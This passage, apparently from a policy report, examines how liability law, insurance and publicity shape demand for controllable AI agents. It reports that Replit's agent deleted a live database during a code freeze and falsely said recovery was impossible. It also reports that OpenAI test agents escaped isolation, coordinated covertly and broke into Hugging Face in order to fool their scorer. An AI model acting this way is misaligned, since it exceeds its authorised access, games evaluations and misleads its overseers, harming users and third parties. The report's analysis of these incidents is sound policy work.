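Under section 14, a company's contracts can be binding without a clerk clicking "accept", which removes one legal reason for keeping a person in the process. But the company bears the cost of a bad order, so it has a reason to cap what its agent can spend. The Act's section 10 also gives companies a small incentive to ask people for confirmation. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program can cancel the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error and they act promptly.

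### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website in November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, and its chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

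Air Canada admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered him a C$200 coupon, which he turned down. Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

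Rivers based Air Canada's liability on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency law. Negligent misrepresentation requires that a company owed the customer a duty of care, carelessly told him something untrue or misleading, and caused him a loss because he reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had given no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers inferred carelessness from the conflict between the chatbot and the web page. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

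The ruling gives companies a reason to prefer controllable agents, because it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. But Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision and that courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada also lost partly because it relied on terms in its contract with passengers without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have worked.

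The buyer of an agent can be fully liable for the harm it does and still pay for only a small part of it when each claim is small. Moffatt, who represented himself, waited 15 months for a few hundred dollars. If a retailer's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds of $200 each, and one customer in 50 pursues the claim and wins, the retailer pays out $4,000 and keeps $196,000. A group lawsuit could recover more, but many American companies rule one out in their terms of sale.

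### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The assembly passed an earlier version of the bill by 70 votes to 1.

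According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), no defendant had ever won with this defence. Its only example of an attempt is Moffatt's case. For that it relies on a press report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, though the words were Rivers's summary. The sponsors wanted to act before companies spent decades testing the argument in court. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature then made clear that defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

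Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The bill is simple, but its power is limited because a customer still has to prove a claim under ordinary law. A retailer may also be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. That argument is close to the defence the bill forbids, and it is easier to make about an inventive agent than a scripted one.

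California's AB 316 adds no penalty, but it matters because it prevents companies from using an AI agent's autonomy as an excuse for harm. If that excuse had become accepted, a company could have lowered its liability by choosing an agent that acted more independently, and the law would have favoured the agents that are hardest to control.

Federal law has changed less. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. But in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A rule about defences in ordinary lawsuits seems a less obvious target, but the order could make other states more hesitant to adopt one.

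### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has made a broader change. Since 1985, manufacturers there have been liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, but lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settled the dispute by including software. The new rules will cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

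A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that can still send updates remains responsible for defects in its software, including those that appear later. These rules suit AI agents, which developers revise constantly. They also give developers a reason to keep the ability to correct their products, since a developer can be liable for not providing necessary safety updates.

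The Directive also helps injured people prove their case. If their claim is plausible, they can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

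But the rules cover only certain kinds of harm to individuals, as these invented cases show.

| What a defective agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Overrides a home heating system and injures someone | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs while tidying a computer | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Deletes a photographer's client files | No, because the data are for professional use |
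| Refuses hundreds of valid refunds | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The retailer's customers would therefore get little from the Directive, and the retailer would get nothing, because only individuals can claim. The Directive covers those who make and supply a product, so a business that only uses an agent isn't liable under it. But a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service can count as its manufacturer, so deployers have a reason not to rebuild agents in ways the developer didn't plan for.

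Two exceptions weaken the pressure on developers. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. This defence could apply to flaws in a model's learned goals, the faults that worry Hendrycks most. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

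In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers, the companies that use AI. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's behaviour. They could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's law, and Europe has increased the pressure on developers of agents much more than on buyers.

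### Disclaimers and empty pockets

Contracts can reduce the developer's liability. Desai and Riedl expect companies to offer AI agents under terms like those of other software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. Business software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays $12,000 a year for an agent that causes it $200,000 in losses may recover no more than $12,000 from the developer.

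When a vendor disclaims liability to a retailer, the retailer bears more of the loss and has more reason to insist on caps and a stop button. But the disclaimer also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm, and only the developer can change how the model was trained. A retailer's disclaimer to its customers gives the retailer less reason to be careful, because customers bear more of the loss if it keeps using a bad agent. Which disclaimer matters more depends on whether the fault lies in the retailer's settings or in the model.

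All of these rules deter a company less if it can't pay damages. An operator with a risky plan can put its agent in a separate company with few assets, so that an injured person who wins in court collects little. The European Directive allows governments to set up schemes that compensate people when the liable company is insolvent, but doesn't require them to.

Such a company might not even need an owner. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern, who argues that some American states' flexible rules on limited liability companies could let a program control a company with no human members. The company would be a legal person, so it could own property and be sued. Unless legislatures change their laws to prevent this, a self-funding agent might be able to control its own company, with no principal whose money is at stake.

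### Harm that nobody can trace

A person can sue only if she knows whose agent harmed her. Agency law gives human agents a reason to name their principals. An agent who hides that he works for someone else becomes personally liable on the contract, as Desai and Riedl explain. An AI agent lacks this incentive because it has no money to lose and can't be a party to the contract.

Desai and Riedl think the technology of online commerce can do the same job. To buy a book, an agent has to go through the seller's systems, which can require it to identify whom it represents and refuse anything outside its authority. This is persuasive for purchases, where both sides want the payment to go through. It helps much less with a false rumour or a break-in, where the victim never agreed to deal with the agent.

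In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants governments to require that autonomous agents be registered and identified, much as cars and companies are registered. Under her related proposal for the most advanced models, commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so they would be enforcing the rule whether or not they cared about the harm it prevents. Regulators could then halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield notes that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI.

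### The person left holding the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Two of her examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, official and public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

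The aftermath of Uber's fatal test drive in Arizona follows the same pattern. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. A year later they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

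Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks, and an employer is usually liable for its employee's negligence anyway, but the company avoided prosecution. The retailer might see a similar advantage in having a clerk approve refunds. If something goes wrong, there will be a record that a person agreed to it, even if the clerk barely looked. Some businesses may require human approval to protect themselves from blame, so the number of companies that require it is a poor measure of how many want control.

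### When the maker accepts liability

Some carmakers have tried the opposite arrangement. In 2015, before it had a self-driving car to sell, Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz later did the same for its motorway system. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD promised to pay for accidents in China caused by its automatic parking. Such a promise makes autonomy more attractive, because the buyer can look away from the road without risking a large bill. In the retailer's case, a developer that repaid every wrong refund would remove the retailer's main reason to check refunds.

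The maker now has a reason to be careful, and it usually knows more about the system than the buyer does, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the market will drift away from control. Mercedes limited its promise accordingly. In Germany the first version worked only on motorways, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h. In 2023 Microsoft similarly offered to cover business customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI assistants' output, provided that they kept its content filters on. Both makers allowed more autonomy but strictly limited the conditions.

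Tesla has instead told drivers that they remain responsible, but this hasn't fully protected it in court. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising Autopilot, had reached for his phone and hit a parked car. The jury put the other two thirds of the blame on him and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

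A developer would offer a guarantee only for work whose losses it could estimate. Suppose the retailer spends $10,000 a year on approving refunds, and the developer expects an unsupervised agent with a payment cap to cause $4,000 of losses. The developer could charge $6,000 to cover them, and both companies would gain. The retailer would drop the approvals but keep the cap, because the developer's estimate depends on it. No developer could make a similar estimate for an agent told to increase the retailer's profit, so guarantees would favour agents with high autonomy and bounded tasks. But this guarantee covers only the retailer's losses. Unless it also covered customers whose valid claims the agent refused, neither company would have to count those customers' losses.

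## What insurers exclude, price and require

A retailer can buy insurance against its agent's mistakes even if the developer offers no guarantee. The insurer could refuse to cover a badly controlled agent, charge more for it, or require safeguards before covering it. Any of these would give careless buyers a reason to choose controllable agents.

But insurance also weakens the buyer's reason to be careful, which insurers call moral hazard. For the error-prone refund agent described earlier, a $50 cap and a clerk for larger refunds cut losses per 1,000 refunds from $5,000 to $145, and the clerk costs $50. If a flat-rate policy covers every loss, the retailer gains nothing from the $50 it spends on the clerk. If the insurer instead sets the premium equal to the losses it expects, the retailer gains $4,805 by keeping the cap and the clerk, the same as it would without insurance.

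Perfectly priced insurance only restores the caution that being insured removes. It makes buyers more cautious than they would be without insurance if the insurer knows more about the risk than they do. It also does so if they could not have paid for all the damage themselves, because the premium reflects the whole loss and not just the part they could pay.

### The boiler inspectors

Steam boilers are the usual example of insurers knowing more about a risk than the owners they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The company inspected the boilers it insured, advised owners on repairs and could withdraw cover. A factory owner might never see an explosion, but the inspectors saw enough boilers to learn which faults came before explosions.

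The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers can regulate well in general. In an article for the Cato Institute, they argue that government regulators have no informational advantage on average and are not paid for performance. Insurers have better information and stronger incentives, according to a review of their work in the legal journal Jotwell, because they keep large databases of losses and compete for customers.

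Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that this claim is overstated. They accept that insurers take steps against moral hazard, but think most of those steps only limit the extra risk that insurance creates. They see daunting obstacles to reducing risk below what it would be without insurance. The history of boiler insurance partly supports them. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost 40 years when an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts then wrote legal rules for boilers, and a national engineering code followed within a decade. Insurers' inspections probably helped, but regulation was still needed.

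An agent is also harder to inspect than a boiler, because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. A boiler's steel plate will be much the same thickness a month after an inspector measures it.

### Exclusions that ignore control

Insurers' most visible response to AI has been to refuse cover. Much of the US market uses standard policy wording written by ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The second applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third only to injury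 and damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition doesn't depend on autonomy or control, so it includes both a program that drafts letters for a clerk and an agent that sends money by itself. A retailer that strictly caps its agent's payments would lose the same cover as one that sets no cap, so these exclusions give nobody a reason to prefer the more controllable agent.

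The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion. It applies to policies for company directors and fiduciaries, and to errors and omissions policies, which pay for financial harm caused by professional mistakes. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, and even claims over a company's own AI policies and procedures, so careful supervision does not preserve coverage here either.

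The ISO forms would matter to the retailer if its agent gave bad assembly advice and a wardrobe fell on a child, but much less if the agent wrongly refused refunds, which injures nobody and damages no property. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% increase in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told the journal that most of this litigation concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. The lawsuits behind the exclusions are therefore not mainly about agents that act without permission.

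An exclusion raises the buyer's share of any loss, as a vendor's disclaimer does, which could make a buyer more careful, but only if the buyer notices it. Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost cover for AI. Her company sells underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she benefits from concern about the gap in cover.

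Firm numbers on adoption are scarce. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption, but said that harsh exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive and that some insurers might cover AI for an additional premium. The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber risk. General policies once covered hacking by default because nobody had thought to exclude it. Insurers then excluded it and began selling separate policies. If AI follows the same path, an agent's controls could start to affect what its owner pays for insurance once separate policies are common.

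### Agents with valid passwords

Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as ransom payments and business interruption, has moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers have added wording confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. However, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

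Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the firm's live databases and their backups in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. There was no intruder, so a typical policy might not pay. The article warns that cover becomes less likely as AI moves from writing text to making changes by itself. This would penalize autonomy even in well-controlled agents. The penalty seems unintended, since it comes from wording that insurers wrote with human attackers in mind.

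The summer's incidents, in which AI developers' agents broke into other companies' systems, prompted insurers to review their policy wording. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (late August 2026) found that most insurers were clarifying how existing policies apply and few were adding exclusions. Some were discussing exclusions for losses at many organisations caused by a fault in a single model, and for expensive decisions made by an agent that is working as designed.

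In December the law firm Stewarts still found that cyber insurers had not widely adopted AI exclusions, and it expected brokers and customers to resist any attempt to introduce them. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) argues that the victim of an autonomous attack may well have cover, since typical policies respond to unauthorised access whoever or whatever gains it. The company whose agent did the damage is less likely to be covered. Its cyber policy may pay only if the policy includes "system failure" and the facts fit, and its errors and omissions policy will generally require a wrongful act by the company. The company may therefore have to pay for the harm itself, which gives it a good reason to control its agent, provided it has the money to pay.

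Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems. It suggests insurers ask customers whether a named person is accountable for each system, what prevents an agent from reaching data outside its task, and which actions company policy forbids. Customers without good answers may face restricted cover or higher premiums. If insurers act on this, they will reward control over agents much more directly than the ISO exclusions do. But neither Mondaq nor Reuters gives an example of a premium that changed because an agent was easier to limit or stop.

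### What one standard requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, comes closest to the boiler insurers' method. It publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, tests agents against it, and uses the results to help their makers get insurance. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside auditors check a company's controls, and the certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months. The voice-software company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories before they qualified for cover. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and insurers can often insist on particular steps.

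AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the full list of controls. AIUC sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list separates what a company should do from what it may do, and companies can leave out some requirements.

| Item in AIUC-1 | Status | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's data access to what its task needs | Should | Controllability, through permissions |
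| Restrict the agent to approved tools | Should | Controllability, through permissions |
| Set rate limits and transaction caps | Should | Controllability |
| Keep logs of the agent's activity | Should | Oversight afterwards, which helps people correct the agent |
| Have outsiders test, at least quarterly, whether the agent exceeds its scope | Should | Controllability, with some indirect evidence about learned goals |
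| Require human approval for sensitive actions | May | Autonomy |
| Let users pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional requirement | Controllability |

The standard gives caps more weight than approvals, which fits the earlier calculation for refunds. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The expected evidence includes a list of permitted tools, transaction limits, records of each tool use and a test in which an assessor tries to provoke unauthorised actions, with human approval only as a supplement.

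AIUC tells the Financial Stability Board that staff at financial firms should be able to pause or constrain an agent, and that firms should test whether this works. Surprisingly, that requirement is optional for companies seeking the certificate.

No requirement deals with a model's learned goals, or with whether the agent's assigned goal has an end. The tests may still indirectly favour bounded tasks, because an assessor can easily tell when a refund agent has gone outside its job but would find this hard to judge for an agent told to increase profit. CompliancePoint says an internal agent with limited data access must meet fewer controls than a customer-facing agent with sensitive data, so narrow permissions also make certification easier.

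AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in certification, and it earns more when more companies want certificates. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The firms whose products they rated paid them, and they gave many bad investments high ratings. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would also cost the company money. This incentive protects buyers only to the extent that AIUC bears those losses itself instead of passing them to other insurers.

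Other specialist policies insure performance. Armilla, a Canadian firm that arranges AI liability cover through the Lloyd's insurance market (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*), has a policy for chatbot errors. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said the policy would have applied to Air Canada's mistaken chatbot if the bot had performed significantly below expectations. If a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly when the policy starts, for example, a fall to 85% might trigger a payment, but its usual 5% of mistakes might not. Munich Re's aiSure also covers risks such as a model performing worse than it should. Policies like these reward predictable agents, which don't necessarily stop when told.

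### Rare losses and shared models

Reuters reports that insurers have relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI, which makes the risk hard to price. The shortage will last longest for the worst losses. If an insurer covers 500 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious loss in a year, it will see no serious loss in about 61% of years. If the agents were twice as dangerous, it would still see none in about 37% of years, so a year without a serious loss is weak evidence that the agents are the safer kind. By the time the insurer has enough years of data, the developers will have replaced the models. It therefore has to rely on tests, and nobody yet knows how well good test results predict fewer claims.

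Insurers depend on losses being mostly independent, so that many customers pay for the few who have accidents. When customers share an AI model, one error can cause losses for many of them at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine from the Financial Times, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

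Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and rarely more than $13 million. Now suppose they all use the same model, and once in a hundred years a flaw in it causes that loss at every retailer. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the bad year costs $1 billion.

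An insurer could exclude shared failures, as some are considering and as cyber insurers have already widely done with attacks by foreign states. In the example, the insurer would also have a strong reason to insist on limits. A $5,000 cap on each retailer's loss would limit the flaw's total cost to $50 million. The cap would have to be enforced outside the model, because a safeguard that runs on the same model could fail at the same time. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and regulators track how many firms use a common model and how long it takes to detect and reverse an agent's mistakes. It also warns that relying on a few certifiers could produce "correlated false confidence".

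Insurers can't impose conditions on companies that don't buy a policy. If insurers can tell which companies have the riskiest agents, those companies face the highest premiums and so have the most reason to go uninsured. Small firms have a further reason, because much of a large policy would cover damages they could never have paid themselves. An insurer that demands expensive safeguards may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition, which Ben-Shahar and Logue see as a strength, can make insurers laxer.

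Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they commonly do for cars. This would bring in the companies most likely to avoid it, and insurers would charge them more if their agents' payments had no cap. It would not help much where victims rarely claim, as with wrongly refused refunds, because insurers would pay out little and set the next premium low.

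## Whether publicised failures reduce demand

A retailer that has never had a serious failure can still learn from other companies' failures. The argument that buyers will choose controllable agents depends on this kind of learning, because a single buyer rarely sees a disaster first-hand. Publicity moves buyers towards safer products only if they hear about the failure, can trace it to a particular product, and have a safer one to buy instead.

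Suppose agents cause 100 serious failures in a year and 40 of them reach the press. If readers can tell which product was responsible in half of those, and a clearly better product exists half the time, buyers have a reason to switch in only ten of the 100 cases. A developer in that market has much less to fear from a failure than one that expects to lose customers after every failure.

Buyers who hear of a failure can stop using agents, switch to another developer, keep the agent but restrict it, or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that either can push a company to improve.

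### Replit's deleted database

Replit's coding agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, it deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, during his 12-day trial of the agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

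Lemkin described the deletion on X, and the agent had admitted it in writing, so readers knew which product was responsible. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use Replit for live software "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit also had many competitors, although nobody had shown that their agents were less likely to delete a database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Over a weekend, Replit began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent's mistake in development would no longer destroy live data. It also worked on easier data recovery and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans.

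Except for the planning mode, these changes limit the damage from a mistake but don't make the agent more likely to obey. One customer's complaint led to better protection for every customer, a clear success for voice.

There is little sign that the deletion drove customers away from Replit. Lemkin publicly welcomed the company's changes and kept building software with Replit. The company reported annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of more than $100 million in June 2025 and $150 million in September, when it announced a new round of funding. These are Replit's own figures, and nobody can know how fast it would have grown without the deletion. But any loss of customers was too small to stop revenue from growing by about half in three months.

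### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had cut the agents off from the open internet and, for this test, from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July.

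OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

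Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. This exposes a weakness in the idea that bounded goals are safer. An agent never finishes an impossible task, so it also needs to be willing to give up. A retailer's agent could get stuck in a similar way if a customer rejects every settlement it is allowed to offer.

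The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, a method they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They didn't assess the company's safeguards or its own investigation, so their findings are much stronger evidence about the agents' behaviour than about how well OpenAI had supervised them.

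The attack easily met the condition that people hear of a failure. The AI Incident Database lists coverage by the Guardian, Reuters, Wired and the Washington Post, among others. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Between those dates, a buyer who read the news couldn't have known which developer to avoid. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

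Buyers who wanted to leave OpenAI over the attack would also have struggled to find a leading developer with a clean record. Anthropic, Google and Meta searched their own records after the attack and said they had found similar behaviour, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

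### Failures that come to light late

Five days was quick compared with some later disclosures. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable. By late September, The Straits Times reports, more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI's agents had become public, ranging from spam-like messages on websites to the Hugging Face attack. Outside researchers had discovered many of them. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

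OpenAI staff had seen some of the signs much earlier. Agents left their first improvised message on 12 May, and one internal team noticed such messages in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators from widening their inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. On 16 September the company published a new disclosure policy, promising to err on the side of transparency.

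Delays in publicising failures matter because buyers choose at particular times. A retailer that signed a one-year contract with OpenAI in June 2026 did so before the public knew about these failures, and it may not choose again until June 2027. By then the contract may cover a different model, and the 2026 news will be a poor guide to it.

Publicity can also penalise developers for being open. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly and publishes 18, while the other barely looks and publishes four. A buyer who counts headlines will choose the second developer, and the first will learn to search less. Wijk and colleagues worried about a similar effect, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their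 conclusions. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. If every developer kept such a log by the same rules, buyers could compare failure rates instead of counting headlines.

Even the failures that reach the press are poorly recorded. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared two public databases of AI incidents. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16. Six incidents appeared in both, so the second database held 30% of the first one's cases. If its 16 entries were also 30% of all such incidents in the press, the total would be about 53, of which the two databases together contain 30.

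This estimate is rough. Both databases rely on news reports and tend to pick up the same famous cases, so the true total may be higher. It may also be lower, because an incident could appear in the other database under a title without the word "agent". The estimate excludes failures that companies do not disclose.

Published reports also rarely record which actions needed approval or how widely the agent could act. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents and found that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how the deployer has set it up. Without those details, a retailer that reads about a failure often can't tell whether to avoid the model or the settings.

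Companies can exploit that uncertainty. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, using access it had inherited from an engineer. Wang and colleagues count this as an agent failure, but Amazon publicly blamed badly configured access controls. Both explanations could be true, and a reader who accepted Amazon's would not see the outage as a reason to avoid Kiro.

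### Developers that held back

Developers sometimes react to failures before customers do. In August OpenAI paused training for GPT-6 Astra, then its next model, for two weeks, and kept a larger training run on hold. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom the blog thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. In September OpenAI stopped training its newest models after agents overstepped their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards, as Letem světem Applem's *OpenAI končí s tréninkem nových AI agentů* (2026) reports.

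Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that developers expect buyers to want control. The model was about to go on sale, and customers would have found it overstepping inside their own systems. A withheld design gets no customers, so one release decision can do more than thousands of purchases to determine which agents spread. Withholding also keeps out designs with faults that buyers couldn't have detected in a trial.

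But OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Governments were already complaining about its agents, and if a customer's agent trespassed on someone else's system, both the customer and the developer could face lawsuits. OpenAI had also recently released GPT-6 Astra, so it had less to lose by delaying the successor than it would have had a year later. And its leaders may have thought the model was dangerous. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling on the industry to move more cautiously.

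Customer preferences are a weaker explanation for the training pauses, because customers don't see training. The test agents harmed Hugging Face and other outsiders, so legal trouble, pressure from governments and concern about worse accidents are more likely motives. The pauses also didn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from selling new products, and both launched models on 22 September.

Rivals' releases will help show how much each motive matters. If a competitor sells a model as persistent and prone to overstepping as OpenAI's, and many customers buy it, OpenAI will face the pressure that Hendrycks describes. If OpenAI still waits until its own model passes the tests, something other than immediate sales is guiding it. If the competitor's customers leave after a few incidents, buyers are enforcing control themselves.

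### What customers did

Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. The later figure comes from unnamed sources cited by Axios, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. A rise of about 75% in under seven weeks is so steep that the two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra between the two dates, and overall demand for AI was growing quickly.

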